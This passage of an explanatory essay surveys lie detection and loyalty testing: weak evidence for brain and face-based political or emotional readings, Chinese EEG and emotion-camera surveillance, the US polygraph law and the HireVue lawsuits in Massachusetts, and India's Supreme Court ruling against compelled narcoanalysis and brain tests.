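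These studies are the best evidence that brain activity contains some information about political beliefs. But a scan produces thousands of measurements per person, so software can easily find patterns in a small sample that do not hold for other people. Research on brain structure shows how much results can shrink in a larger sample. In 2011 Kanai and colleagues reported that, among 90 London students, conservatism had a correlation of 0.23 with the size of the right amygdala, a region involved in processing threats, and liberalism had a correlation of 0.27 with the size of the anterior cingulate cortex. Petropoulos Petalas and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2024 with 928 Dutch people. The link with the amygdala was about a third as strong, and they could not confirm the link with the anterior cingulate cortex. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.07 would place about 52 per cent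 of people in the correct half of the political range.

The Hefei centre could not have used these methods unchanged. Scalp EEG records mostly from the brain's surface and detects activity poorly in deep structures such as the amygdala. The studies also depended on participants stating their politics honestly, because researchers needed those answers to train or check their predictions. Disloyal party members have good reason to hide their views, so training the software on members' own statements would teach it to classify many secret dissenters as loyal.

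### What a face can show

In 2019 *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists, reviewed more than 1,000 studies of facial movement and emotion. It found that adults scowl when angry about 30 per cent of the time. This is more often than chance would predict, so a scowl is some evidence of anger. But a camera system that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss about 70 per cent of angry people. It would also flag people who were scowling because they were concentrating or had a stomach ache.

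This is a problem for a device that scores both attention and acceptance, because a member frowning over a difficult passage might be paying close attention and still look hostile. Expressions also vary with culture and situation. Weiss (2022) reported that Microsoft had recently decided to stop selling emotion detection software because people show emotions in different ways.

The centre might answer that it did not rely on the face alone. Skin conductance would not help to distinguish approval from dislike. EEG might, because some psychologists associate greater activity at the left front of the brain with being drawn towards something, but anger can produce the same pattern, so an angry dissident might resemble an enthusiastic supporter.

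### Brain-sensing caps and emotion cameras

Other monitoring projects in China had more practical aims. In April 2018 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese companies were putting EEG sensors in workers' caps and helmets. At Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric, managers used the readings to adjust the pace of production and redesign tasks. Researchers at Ningbo University said more than a dozen factories and businesses used their version of the sensors. When the sensors detected a worrying emotional state, a manager could give the worker a day off or move them to a less critical job. The Shanghai company Deayea made caps to detect tiredness in train drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai high-speed line.

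Safety is a strong reason to measure fatigue, since a tired train driver or power worker could be dangerous. Researchers can also check fatigue measurements against reaction times or whether someone falls asleep, but they have no comparable check for loyalty. The productivity claims are weaker. A manager at the state power company in Zhejiang credited the caps with about two billion yuan in extra profit since 2014, but the report included no comparison with similar sites without them. Outside experts doubted that such simple sensors could identify emotions reliably.

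An experiment in a Beijing high school gives a better idea of the practical limits. *Inter-brain coupling reflects disciplinary differences in real-world classroom learning* describes how pupils wore EEG headbands in mathematics and Chinese lessons for a semester. One of the 37 pupils in the class declined to take part. The researchers excluded two of the other 36 because poor contact at one electrode made more than 85 per cent of each pupil's recording unusable. Such people can be left out of a study, but a party official would have to decide whether a bad recording meant a loose electrode or an uncooperative member.

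In 2021 an anonymous software engineer told the BBC that they had installed emotion-recognition cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people. The engineer said the authorities had tested the cameras on Uyghurs and, as Sankaran recounts, called the system "similar to a lie detector but with far more advanced technology". According to the BBC, it produced a pie chart in which red indicated a negative or anxious state of mind. A person in a Xinjiang police station has good reason to be anxious whether or not they have done anything wrong.

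This account rests largely on one unnamed source, who showed the BBC photographs of five detainees. The Chinese embassy in London did not respond directly to the allegation but said the government guaranteed the rights of all ethnic groups. Chinese authorities generally justify advanced surveillance as a way to prevent crime. Xiao Qiang, a critic of China's digital controls, told CNN that such technology can make cities safer, but that the authorities also use it for political persecution.

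### Harm from an invalid score

No public evidence shows that anyone lost a post or faced punishment because of the Hefei device. However, even an inaccurate device can change people's behaviour, because members who believe that a low score could damage their careers will try to produce a high one.

The device is likely to force party members to display enthusiasm. An unwelcome expression could already bring punishment in China without any sensors. In March 2018 a journalist rolled her eyes on television at another reporter's flattering question during the annual session of the national legislature. Her employer immediately took her off the assignment, according to Radio Free Asia. That same year a high school in Hangzhou installed cameras that analysed pupils' expressions and alerted teachers to inattention. One pupil told local media that he no longer dared to let his mind wander. The school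 could count that as a success because teachers want pupils to pay attention, but a party member who has to look grateful must also hide boredom, doubt and disagreement.

Hung Ching-fu, a political scientist in Taiwan, told Huang that China's surveillance was likely to make people censor themselves or live in fear. Party members might avoid critical books or frank conversations in case these changed how they later reacted to party material. Such caution would also make the scores less informative for the party. Hung referred to the "dictator's dilemma", in which powerful rulers lose touch with the people they govern. Leaders who rewarded high scores would find it harder to tell real support from pretence.

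The sensors might also consistently misread some loyal members. Someone who naturally sweats little or has a less expressive face could score low every time, and repeating the test would only make the error look more convincing. Medication or facial paralysis could have the same effect.

A member with a low score for "emotional identification" would have no evidence to rebut it, like an employee with a low eye-tracking score. Saying "I do feel grateful" would not help, because a disloyal member would say the same. The centre's summary, as translated, mentions no way for a member to challenge a score. The test would also conflict with freedom of thought, the human right to hold beliefs without having to reveal them. The European Union now bans systems that sort individuals by political opinions deduced from their biometric data.

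## American limits on lie detectors at work, from the polygraph to AI-scored interviews

In the mid-1980s, private businesses commissioned most of the roughly two million polygraph tests given each year in the United States, mainly to screen job applicants. Shops, banks and other firms whose staff handled cash or stock hoped to reject people who might steal.

The Senate heard testimony that about 400,000 workers a year suffered some penalty after wrongly failing a polygraph, equal to one in five of the two million tests given. That figure must rest on an assumed error rate, because employers rarely learned whether a rejected applicant had told the truth. The assumption was not absurd, since in the National Research Council's later example of staff screening, a test set to catch most spies also flagged 16 per cent of loyal employees.

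In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the science and found some evidence that polygraphs worked in criminal investigations, but very little on screening job applicants. Three years later the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked several examiners to find out who had stolen a camera from a magazine's office, and told each of them that a different employee was under suspicion. Nobody had stolen the camera, but each examiner picked out the employee CBS had named. A television demonstration with only a few tests cannot give an error rate, but it showed that an examiner's expectations could affect the result, which is a risk when employers brief the examiner beforehand.

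### The argument in Congress

Employers told Congress that employee theft cost them billions of dollars a year, and that a business should be free to decide whom it trusted with its money. Examiners could cite applicants who had admitted past thefts during the interview. The Reagan administration thought the matter should be left to the states. Opponents of a ban also found it odd that Congress would forbid private firms to use a test that the government's own security agencies relied on.

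Employers had a problem with theft, but their losses were not evidence that the polygraph reduced it. Supporters of a ban argued that the test was too inaccurate to decide who got a job, and that consent meant little when applicants needed the work and refusing made them look guilty. Workers also complained of questions about their sex lives, politics and union membership, which had little to do with theft.

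Many states, starting with Massachusetts in 1959, had already restricted the tests, but the rules varied widely and a firm could send an applicant across a state border to be tested. The House passed a federal bill 254 to 158 in November 1987, and the Senate passed its version 69 to 27 the following March. Ronald Reagan signed the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* that June, and it took effect in December.

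### What employers may not do

The Act defines lie detectors to include polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any "similar device", mechanical or electrical, if someone uses the device or its results to give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual". Because the definition depends partly on the device's purpose, it applies whether or not the device works.

Most private employers may not require, request or even suggest a lie detector test. This addresses coerced consent, since an employer cannot defend a test by showing that the worker agreed to it. Workers cannot sign the protection away in a contract. Employers may not fire, discipline or turn down a person for refusing a test, and they may not use or ask about the results of a test that someone else gave.

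The Labor Department's regulations also prohibit sham tests. An employer may not connect someone to a machine that is not measuring anything, leave a polygraph in the room during questioning, or hint that one might be used later. These rules rule out the bogus pipeline, a technique in which people confess because they believe the machine works.

Employers may cooperate with a police investigation, for instance by letting officers test a suspect on the premises, but they may not pay for the test or receive its results.

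The regulations exclude written and oral "honesty tests", even when a machine scores them. These tests ask, for example, whether the applicant has ever taken anything from work or how a firm should treat a thief. Employers who could no longer use the polygraph could still screen for honesty with questionnaires, which at least let applicants control their answers.

### The exemptions

The Act does not apply to federal, state or local government, so agencies such as the FBI can test their staff. The federal government may also test certain contractors in intelligence and defence work. According to *Employee Polygraph Protection*, a summary of congressional staff's rights, a later law gave these staff the same protections as private workers, with an exception for the Capitol Police.

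The three exemptions for private employers allow only the polygraph, so a firm that may give its guards polygraph tests still cannot use voice analysis or an eye-tracking test such as EyeDetect.

| Exemption | Whom the employer may test | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and other economic loss | Employees who had access to the property and whom the employer reasonably suspects | Needs additional supporting evidence |
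| Security firms | Applicants for jobs protecting cash, power plants, water supplies and similar assets | Cannot be the sole reason for a decision |
| Makers and distributors of controlled drugs | Applicants with direct access to the drugs, and employees with access when an investigation is under way | Cannot be the sole reason for a decision |

The exemption for theft suits the polygraph best, because access and suspicion raise the base rate. Suppose cash disappears from a safe and one of three suspected employees took it. With the error rates from the National Research Council's example, which catch 80 per cent of the guilty and flag 16 per cent of the innocent, the chance that a flagged employee is the thief is

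(0.8 × 1/3) / [(0.8 × 1/3) + (0.16 × 2/3)] ≈ 71 per cent.

That still leaves a substantial chance of accusing the wrong person. If a security firm uses the same test on applicants, and one in a hundred is a thief, only about 5 per cent of those who fail are thieves. Congress allowed this kind of screening for jobs where a dishonest recruit could do the most damage, such as at a nuclear plant, but the polygraph is no more accurate for those jobs.

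### Safeguards and penalties

A worker who takes a permitted polygraph can stop it at any time. The employer must give written notice of the test's time and place, explain how it works, and allow the worker to consult a lawyer or representative before each phase. The worker sees every question in writing beforehand. Examiners may not ask about religion, racial opinions, politics, sexual behaviour or union activity. They also may not run the test if a doctor has given sufficient written evidence of a condition that could distort the responses.

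Each test must last at least 90 minutes, and an examiner may complete no more than five in a day, which makes rapid mass screening impractical. Before acting on a bad result, the employer must interview the worker again and give them the examiner's conclusions, the questions and the charts. In theft cases, the employer must already have given the worker a signed statement of the loss and the grounds for suspicion.

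The Act bars private examiners from asking an armoured car guard about political beliefs, but it does not protect FBI staff, who must rely on the Constitution and their agency's own rules.

The requirement for supporting evidence is weaker than it looks because, in theft cases, the employer's reasons for choosing whom to test can also count as that evidence. If a manager suspects a cashier because she was on duty when the money disappeared, that fact can justify both the test and, together with a failed test, her dismissal. Anything the worker says during the test can count too, so an anxious or false admission may serve as the supporting evidence.

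The original Act set a maximum civil penalty of $10,000. The Labor Department can ask a court to stop violations, and workers can sue within three years for a job, promotion or lost pay. The Act also leaves stricter state laws in place, so Massachusetts could keep its broader ban.

### Privacy rulings for public employees

Two state supreme courts had protected some of the government workers whom Congress left out. In *Long Beach City Employees Association v. City of Long Beach* (1986), the California Supreme Court ruled that the city could not force its employees to take polygraphs during a theft investigation. California law barred private employers from requiring the tests but exempted public employers. The court held that the city had no sufficient reason to treat its employees differently from private-sector workers, and relied on the right to privacy in the state constitution.

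The Texas Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1987, in a case the Texas State Employees Union brought against the state's mental health department. The department required employees to take polygraphs in certain investigations, including those into suspected patient abuse, and could punish anyone who refused. It had a better reason for testing than most employers, because patients in state institutions may be unable to report abuse or make others believe them. The court accepted that protecting patients was important but held that the policy violated a right to privacy implied by the Texas constitution.

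An employer could address inaccuracy with a more reliable test, but the privacy objection would remain. A test that worked perfectly would intrude further, because it would reveal more of what a person had chosen to keep private. Courts that rely on privacy still have to weigh the intrusion against the employer's reasons, and another court might decide differently for police officers or intelligence staff.

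In 1997 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, published a code of practice on workers' personal data. The code advises against polygraphs, "truth-verification equipment" and similar tests in both public and private employment, with no exemption for theft or security work. It is not binding, so a worker cannot sue an employer for ignoring it.

### Brendan Baker's interview with CVS

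In January 2021 Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job at the pharmacy chain CVS in Massachusetts. CVS had him record answers to questions on HireVue, a video interview platform that many large companies use, and did not hire him. In 2023 Baker sued, arguing that the interview was an illegal lie detector test.

The Massachusetts law covers more than the federal Act. It defines a lie detector test to include any device or "written examination" whose results are used to help detect deception, verify truthfulness or judge a person's honesty. It binds public as well as private employers, and the only exception is for tests that law enforcement agencies give in criminal investigations. Job applications must include a notice that lie detector tests are illegal, and people can claim at least $500 each time an employer violates their rights under the law.

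Baker's *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) describes how he believed the interview worked. Applicants might have to explain what integrity meant to them or say whether they would report a colleague who falsified records. HireVue then sent the video to emotion-analysis software from Affectiva, which labelled facial movements and tracked reactions such as fear, contempt and smirking. HireVue combined such signals with tone of voice and eye contact to produce an "employability" score, which employers could tailor to their needs.

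The complaint relied heavily on HireVue's own marketing. A company blog had promoted video interviews as a way to "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers". HireVue also described a conscientious employee as having "an innate sense of integrity and honor". These quotations suggest that HireVue thought its product could help judge honesty, but they do not establish that software decided whether Baker was lying, or that CVS asked it to. An employer can ask about integrity to hear how an applicant thinks, as human interviewers have always done.

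It is also uncertain whether software scored Baker's facial expressions. HireVue announced in the month he applied that it had stopped analysing facial expressions, and even the complaint places that analysis in the recent past. The company later told The Boston Globe (2023) that it had dropped audio analysis too, though it still used machine learning to score transcripts of the answers. No public evidence connects CVS's decision not to hire Baker to a judgement about his honesty.

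In October 2023, CVS failed to end the case early (Manganis, 2023, *CVS Can't Defeat Job Seeker's AI Lie Detector Claim*). It then asked the court to dismiss the claim about the missing notice, arguing that the omission had not injured Baker and that private individuals could not sue over it. Judge Patti Saris rejected both arguments on 16 February in *Baker v. CVS Health Corp.* (2024).

Saris found it plausible that Baker took the interview partly because he had not seen the notice. According to a passage quoted by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the notice would not have identified HireVue as a lie detector, but "it would have primed him to view the interview more critically". She also read the law's right to sue as covering violations of the notice rule.

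The ruling allowed the claim to continue but did not decide whether a HireVue interview was a lie detector test. CVS settled in July 2024, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), so the court never examined what the software measured or how CVS used the score.

### The later Massachusetts cases

The settlement encouraged others to sue. Within two months, Baker's law firm had sued two retailers, and over the next year or so applicants brought dozens of class actions against companies in several industries. Many of these suits concerned only the missing notice. Venable (2024), a law firm that advises employers, had described lawyers like Baker's as "creative" for applying "time-worn" laws to video interviews.

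In one of the new cases, Mozart Saint Cyr, who had applied to JPMorgan Chase, argued that the bank's HireVue interview was a lie detector test. Judge Brian Murphy dismissed that claim in October 2025 because Saint Cyr had not shown why the bank would use the interview to assess truthfulness. According to the extracts in Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025), Murphy accepted that HireVue could be a lie detector if an employer used it as one, but said that an IQ test could be one too if an employer believed that people with certain scores were deceitful.

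This is a sensible reading of a law that refers to purpose. Without it, almost any interview could be illegal, because an interviewer usually learns something about a candidate's honesty. But this reading requires applicants to describe the employer's purpose in their complaint, before they have any right to see its instructions to the software company. Saint Cyr appealed, and the judges seemed doubtful about his case at a hearing in July 2026, according to *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (Cullen, 2026). No decision appears to have followed by early December.

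Justin Korn had more success against Amazon in February 2026, over a test that used no camera or bodily signal. Amazon's "Workstyle Assessment" asked applicants to rate statements about topics such as planning and persistence. It also warned them that Amazon used "mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses", including attempts to fabricate, and that detection could affect future applications. Judge William Young found it plausible that this made the questionnaire a lie detector test under state law, according to HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers. As in Baker's case, the ruling only let the claim proceed.

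Amazon might reply that it was looking for cheating, such as outside help, rather than lies. Another judge had dismissed a similar case against AT&T two weeks earlier. *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims* (Manganis, 2026) reports that the company had only told applicants to answer honestly. Amazon's warning went further by describing a way to catch applicants who did not.

In these early rulings, a company's wording has mattered more than its sensors. The claim about Amazon's questionnaire, which included a warning about fabrication, has so far survived, while Murphy dismissed the claim about JPMorgan's video interview. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, advises companies to avoid suppliers that promise "deception detection" or "honesty scoring", and to ask existing suppliers to change such language. Some suppliers may respond by dropping doubtful features,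 while others may keep the same software and describe it differently.

The notice requirement is easier to enforce because anyone can check an application form, but a Massachusetts judge has limited its value to applicants. In December 2025, the judge, who sits on the Suffolk Superior Court, dismissed several combined cases against retailers that had left out the notice (Murphy, 2025, *Judge: job applicants can't sue over lie detector violation*). None of the retailers had used a lie detector. The judge found that the omission broke the law but had made no practical difference to the applicants (New England Biz Law Update, 2025).

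The two outcomes are compatible, since Baker said the notice would have changed his decision to take an interview he believed was a lie detector test. But even a perfect notice tells applicants that lie detectors are illegal, not that software will analyse their voice or face, so they may read it and still not recognise the test when they take it.

### Which new tools count as lie detectors?

Congress has not updated the federal definition of a lie detector in the U.S. Code (*Definitions*, 2024). The Labor Department considered how it applied to newer technology in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* (Looman, 2024), guidance for its field staff. According to JD Supra's *Welcoming Our Robot Overlords*, the department concluded that the Act covers AI that uses eye measurements, voice analysis, micro-expressions or body movements to detect lies. The guidance was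 not binding, and President Trump has since revoked the executive order that prompted it, but its conclusion follows easily from the Act itself.

The definitions and rulings so far suggest the following position:

| Tool | Federal Act | Massachusetts law |
|---|---|---|
| Eye-tracking test sold as a lie detector | Yes | Yes |
| App that flags lies in a video call | Very probably | Yes |
| Voice stress software that reports only "stress" | Yes | Depends on the employer's purpose |
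| Video interview scored for "engagement" or "fit" | Only if used to judge honesty | Only if used to judge honesty |
| Written honesty questionnaire | No | Yes |

Among the newer tools, apps such as LiarLiar and PolygrAI most clearly count as lie detectors. Their makers sell them as a way to spot lies in video calls from signals such as facial movement and heart rate. Such an app runs on an electrical device with a camera, and if it estimates a person's pulse, it measures one of the same things as a polygraph. Replacing a sensor with a webcam therefore seems unlikely to make the test legal, even if an employer argues that an app is software rather than a "device". The poor accuracy of face analysis on strangers is no defence, because the legal definition of a lie detector depends on what the employer is trying to find out.

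The Act restricts employers, not the sale of the apps, so a customer or a suspicious spouse can use one freely, but a recruiter cannot because the Act treats anyone acting in an employer's interest as an employer. Secret use is also banned, since employers may not cause someone to undergo a test even indirectly. But an applicant whom a recruiter secretly tests during a call sees no electrodes or examiner, and may never know to complain.

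Software that analyses only words is harder to classify. A language model could read an interview transcript and estimate whether the applicant was lying. That looks like an opinion about honesty from an electrical device, but it also resembles a machine-scored oral honesty test, which federal regulations do not count as a lie detector. The exception dates from 1991, when the Labor Department was thinking of questionnaires. A court would have to decide whether it also covers software that looks for deception in an ordinary conversation.

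A company can avoid most of these difficulties by claiming to measure something other than honesty. Software that scores "engagement", "confidence" or "fit" does not explicitly rate honesty, even if it uses the same facial movements as a lie detector. Voice stress analysis is the exception, because the federal regulations cover it whether or not it produces a verdict on honesty, but they have no such rule for cameras. If a manager treats a low "authenticity" score as a sign that an applicant is lying, that use should bring the tool within the Act. Proving that the manager did so would probably require internal messages or a manager's testimony.

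The same gap affects tests of loyalty. An employer could record employees' faces while they watched a message from the chief executive and score how warmly they responded. The score might fall outside both laws, because liking the company is not the same as being honest. The case for applying them would be stronger if the employer compared the score with what staff said about their commitment to identify pretence, because the software would then be helping to judge whether they were telling the truth.

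Discrimination law may cover some tools that lie detector laws do not, because it can apply to a test's effects as well as its purpose. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Emotify, a hiring test from Criteria Corporation. Criteria says Emotify measures emotional intelligence by asking applicants to interpret other people's facial expressions. The company does not claim that the test detects lies. The ACLU argues that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out autistic applicants who could do the job.

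## India's ruling against compelled lie detection and brain tests

By the 2000s Indian police were testing suspects and witnesses with polygraphs, "truth serum" interviews and recordings of brain activity. Courts sometimes ordered the tests without the person's consent. In 2010 the Supreme Court of India ruled in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka* that the authorities may not force anyone to take any of these tests. Chief Justice Balakrishnan's judgment describes how the police used each technique.

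Indian examiners mostly used the polygraph with comparison questions, as American examiners do. A government laboratory manual from 2005 called for testing victims of alleged sexual offences as well as the accused.

In a truth serum interview, or narcoanalysis, an anaesthetist injects a light dose of sodium pentothal, which hospitals use in larger doses for general anaesthesia. The anaesthetist controls the flow to keep the person in a trance-like state while a forensic psychologist asks questions. The drug makes people talk more freely but not necessarily more truthfully. Some can still lie, while others become very suggestible or invent stories. In several cases investigators leaked videos of the interviews to the media.

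The brain test before the court was the Brain Electrical Activation Profile (BEAP), which works like a concealed information test. The examiner presents words, sounds or pictures connected with the crime among neutral ones and looks for the P300 brain wave as the sign of recognition. Because the test looks for recognition, an innocent person who already knows the details may react to them too.

### How BEOS works

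Another Indian test, the Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature, or BEOS, makes a bolder claim. Its inventor, the neuroscientist Champadi Raman Mukundan, says it can distinguish a memory of doing something from a memory of seeing it. A *New York Times* report by Giridharadas (2008), *India's Novel Use of Brain Scans in Courts Is Debated*, describes the procedure:

1. Investigators turn their theory of the crime into short statements in the first person, such as "I bought arsenic".
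2. They attach 32 electrodes to the suspect's scalp.
3. The suspect sits silently with closed eyes and listens to the statements, mixed with neutral ones such as "The sky is blue".
4. Software compares the brain's responses and looks for activity that the inventors associate with reliving an experience.
5. If it finds that activity after a statement about the crime, the examiner reports that the suspect has "experiential knowledge" of it.

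In a BEOS test, the investigators supply the whole story, and the software can only indicate whether the suspect's brain responded to it. The suspect never answers a question, so BEOS does not test whether an answer is a lie.

According to *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020), the reported accuracy of P300-based tests in laboratories often exceeds 90 per cent, although a few research groups have produced most of the work. These findings do not validate BEOS, because small changes in how examiners run such a test can greatly affect its results.

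The neutral statements are a particular weakness, because someone suspected of poisoning a former partner will probably respond more strongly to "I bought arsenic" than to "The sky is blue", whether or not she did it. A concealed information test would compare arsenic with other poisons, and would be informative only if the suspect had not already learned which poison the police suspected.

Murphy and Rissman cite research that lends some plausibility to Mukundan's distinction between doing and seeing, suggesting that the brain may process memories differently depending on how closely they concern a person's own life. But they point out that people sometimes remember imagined or suggested events as real, and that questioning can strengthen a memory. A suspect who has heard the accusation many times may have pictured the crime in detail. Researchers would have to test BEOS on people whose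 past actions they could verify to find out how often it misclassifies such images as memories of experience.

### The conviction of Aditi Sharma

Aditi Sharma and Udit Bharati were engaged and living in Pune when she met Pravin Khandelwal. She left with Khandelwal for Delhi. Prosecutors said that she later returned, asked Bharati to meet her at a McDonald's and gave him food containing arsenic. The police charged both Sharma and Khandelwal, by then her husband, with murder. Sharma, who was 24 at the time of the verdict, has always said she is innocent.

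Wooster's case summary, *State of Maharashtra v. Sharma*, confirms that Sharma agreed to take a BEOS test. According to Murphy and Rissman, the statements that produced signs of experiential knowledge included "I had an affair with Udit", "I called Udit", and others about buying arsenic and putting it in sweets. The statements about the relationship could not help establish guilt, because Sharma would remember her former fiancé whether or not she had killed him. Only the statements about the poisoning could, and she had good reason to react to those even if she was innocent.

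On 12 June 2008 Judge S. S. Phansalkar-Joshi convicted Sharma and devoted nine pages of the ruling to defending BEOS. The judge accepted the view of Sunny Joseph, a state forensic investigator who had previously worked on BEOS with Mukundan, that the scan proved she had committed the murder and had not merely heard about it. The evidence also included a polygraph test. *BEOS ruling from Indian court* (Murphy, 2008), a post on a Stanford Law School site, reported that Sharma and her husband received life sentences. In 2006 a judge in Gujarat had been more cautious, treating a BEOS result only as support for evidence that was already strong.

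Joseph said Mukundan and the state had tested BEOS extensively. But no independent study had validated it, and no respected scientific journal had published its results. Peter Rosenfeld, whose American laboratory helped to develop the P300 tests, told Giridharadas that he did not find such technologies credible without serious peer review and independent replication. Michael Gazzaniga, another American neuroscientist, showed a promotional dossier on BEOS to colleagues and concluded that the work was "shaky at best".

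Keith Ashcroft, a British forensic psychologist who had met the Indian team, defended the test by saying that it had helped convict defendants. But a conviction cannot show that a test is accurate if the court relied on the test to convict.

The Bombay High Court later released the couple on bail. *Update on Indian BEOS case* (Murphy, 2009) reports that the court found no real evidence that Khandelwal had joined a conspiracy. The judges were not convinced by the evidence that Sharma had possessed the poisoned food, and thought someone might have planted it. Neither order mentioned BEOS, but the decision undermined the physical evidence that was supposed to support the brain test. Bail is not an acquittal, and it is unclear how the case ended.

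Maharashtra, the state that includes Pune, tested about 75 suspects and witnesses with BEOS between late 2006 and September 2008. In the six months after Sharma's conviction, the same laboratory supplied evidence in the murder convictions of two more people.

### The government's case for compulsory tests

The Supreme Court heard a group of appeals, the earliest from 2004, by people who objected to compulsory tests. The national government, its Central Bureau of Investigation and the state of Karnataka defended the practice. They argued that citizens have a duty to help investigators, that the tests cause no bodily harm, and that better information would help clear the innocent as well as convict the guilty. They also said police would use the results as leads, not as evidence at trial.

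Their two stronger arguments were that a test might reveal a planned attack in time to save lives, and that brain tests and drugs were a milder alternative to the beatings and other "third degree" methods that Indian police were widely alleged to use.

The judges doubted that the tests would help in an emergency. Examiners need time to prepare and interpret a polygraph or brain test, and investigators must check what a drugged suspect says against other evidence. The judges also did not accept that the police would reserve compulsory tests for terrorism and other grave crimes, since figures presented to the court showed that investigators had used them regardless of the offence. They said that the remedy for police beatings was better training, more resources and stronger accountability, and that it made no sense to replace one form of improper conduct with another.

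The judges reasoned that a court could not create an exception for useful investigations, even if a government argued that a slow or unreliable test might occasionally save lives. Their main reason was that the constitutional rights at issue remain enforceable even in a declared national emergency.

### Is a bodily response testimony?

India's constitution protects an accused person from being "compelled to be a witness against himself". The police can still collect physical evidence. In 1961, the Supreme Court allowed them to compel accused people to give fingerprints and handwriting samples, reasoning that being a witness means conveying personal knowledge and that giving a fingerprint does not do this.

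Several High Courts had treated polygraph and brain tests as physical evidence. They reasoned that the examiner relies on measurements, not on what the person says, and that a BEAP subject does not speak at all. A 1954 Supreme Court decision seemed to support them because it described testimony as a deliberate act, and a P300 brain response is involuntary.

The Supreme Court disagreed because a lie detector or brain test is meant to show what a person knows or believes, unlike a blood sample, which can show what the person has drunk. Balakrishnan wrote that the examiner obtains knowledge from the person's mind that investigators could not otherwise have had. It did not matter that the response was involuntary, since the right protects a person's choice between speaking and staying silent, and a compulsory test removes that choice.

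Together with the earlier cases, the ruling produces these results:

| Evidence | May police compel it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints or handwriting samples | Yes | They serve only for comparison with other material |
| Blood, hair or DNA | Yes | They are physical evidence |
| A nod or a pointing finger | No | It communicates what the person knows |
| A truth serum interview | No | The person speaks, although drugged |
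| A polygraph or BEAP test | No | The examiner infers what the person knows |

India's criminal procedure code allowed a doctor to examine an arrested person's sweat, among other substances, using reasonable force if necessary. The government argued that the code's phrase "such other tests" also covered polygraphs and brain tests. The judges disagreed. Everything on the list was physical evidence, they said, so the phrase should cover only tests of the same kind. The code therefore let a doctor analyse a suspect's sweat for a drug but did not let an examiner measure sweating to detect lies.

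This is a persuasive reading of the right to silence. If evidence lost protection whenever the person had no control over it, people would have the least protection against the most effective forms of compulsion. But the boundary remains uncertain, because a suspect who turns pale when a detective mentions a hiding place also reveals knowledge without choosing to, and courts do not normally treat that as compelled testimony. The best distinction may be that police notice the pale face during questioning, whereas they force someone to take a lie detector test specifically to get information from their body.

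The US Supreme Court had noticed the same problem in *Schmerber v. California* (1966). Police had a doctor take blood from Armando Schmerber against his will while he was in hospital after a car accident, and the blood showed that he was drunk. The justices upheld his conviction by five votes to four, because the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers testimony but not physical evidence. But Justice William Brennan wrote in the majority opinion that some tests that seem physical, such as lie detector tests, may really be used to obtain testimony. He wrote that compelling someone to take a test that uses bodily responses, "whether willed or not", to judge guilt would "evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth Amendment".

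The Indian judges relied on this passage, but it was an aside in a case about blood and does not bind American courts. In 1988 the US Supreme Court defined testimony as a communication that explicitly or implicitly states a fact or discloses information. A prosecutor could argue that a person who produces a brain wave is not communicating anything. The defence could answer that the prosecutor wants the brain wave because it discloses information.

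Nita Farahany, an American law professor, argued in *Incriminating Thoughts* (2012) that courts should stop forcing such evidence into two categories. She proposed a spectrum that runs from identifying features, such as fingerprints, through automatic responses and stored memories to words a person says aloud or silently. This describes brain tests more accurately, but BEOS uses an automatic response as evidence of a stored memory, and a court would still have to decide how much protection each deserves.

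American courts have more often dealt with defendants who wanted to use brain tests to prove their innocence. In Iowa, Terry Harrington took a P300-based test called Brain Fingerprinting. Its inventor, Lawrence Farwell, said the results showed that Harrington had no memory of details of a murder. Harrington won his appeal in 2003, but only because prosecutors had withheld police reports about another suspect, and the judges did not consider the test. Two years later, an Oklahoma court rejected similar evidence from a man on death row, finding that only Farwell's own statement supported his claims about the technique.

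### Personal liberty and mental privacy

The right against self-incrimination protects people only if they risk criminal charges. A forced test can also cause other harms, such as police harassment, surveillance or public stigma. The Indian court relied on the constitution's guarantee of personal liberty to cover these cases.

The judges distinguished privacy of the body from privacy of the mind. The law allows the police to intrude on the body through arrests, searches and medical examinations, but no statute allowed them to interfere forcibly with a person's mental processes. The judges therefore held that compulsory tests violate mental privacy. They applied this to victims too, ruling that nobody who reports an offence may be forced to take a test.

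The judges also found compulsory tests incompatible with a fair trial. A lawyer can advise a suspect not to answer a question, but that advice is useless if the examiner can get the answer by drugging the suspect or recording their brain activity. The results may also influence a judge who later rules them inadmissible, because in India the same judge decides both what evidence to admit and whether the defendant is guilty.

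The judges also described all three compulsory tests as cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, a description that is easier to accept for a forced injection than for electrodes on the scalp. Their reasoning about silence and mental privacy does not depend on that description. Nor does it depend on the tests' poor reliability, because a perfectly accurate brain test would take away the choice to stay silent even more completely.

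The judgment bars forced tests in criminal investigations "or otherwise", which should prevent an Indian state agency from physically forcing an official to take a loyalty test. It is less clear whether an agency could dismiss an official who refused. Balakrishnan noted that the right against self-incrimination does not cover administrative proceedings, so the official would have to rely on personal liberty and argue that the threat of dismissal amounted to compulsion. The judges also warned that accepting lie detectors in criminal justice could encourage private parties to use them, and that employers might one day use brain tests to distinguish between employees.

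### Safeguards for volunteers

The court still allowed the tests for people who agree to them. It made binding the guidelines that India's National Human Rights Commission had issued for polygraphs in 2000, and extended similar safeguards to truth serum interviews and brain tests. The suspect must have a lawyer, and the lawyer and police must explain the test's physical, emotional and legal consequences. A magistrate must record the consent, after considering how long the person has been in detention and how the police have questioned them. An independent body, such as a hospital, must then carry out the test with a lawyer present.

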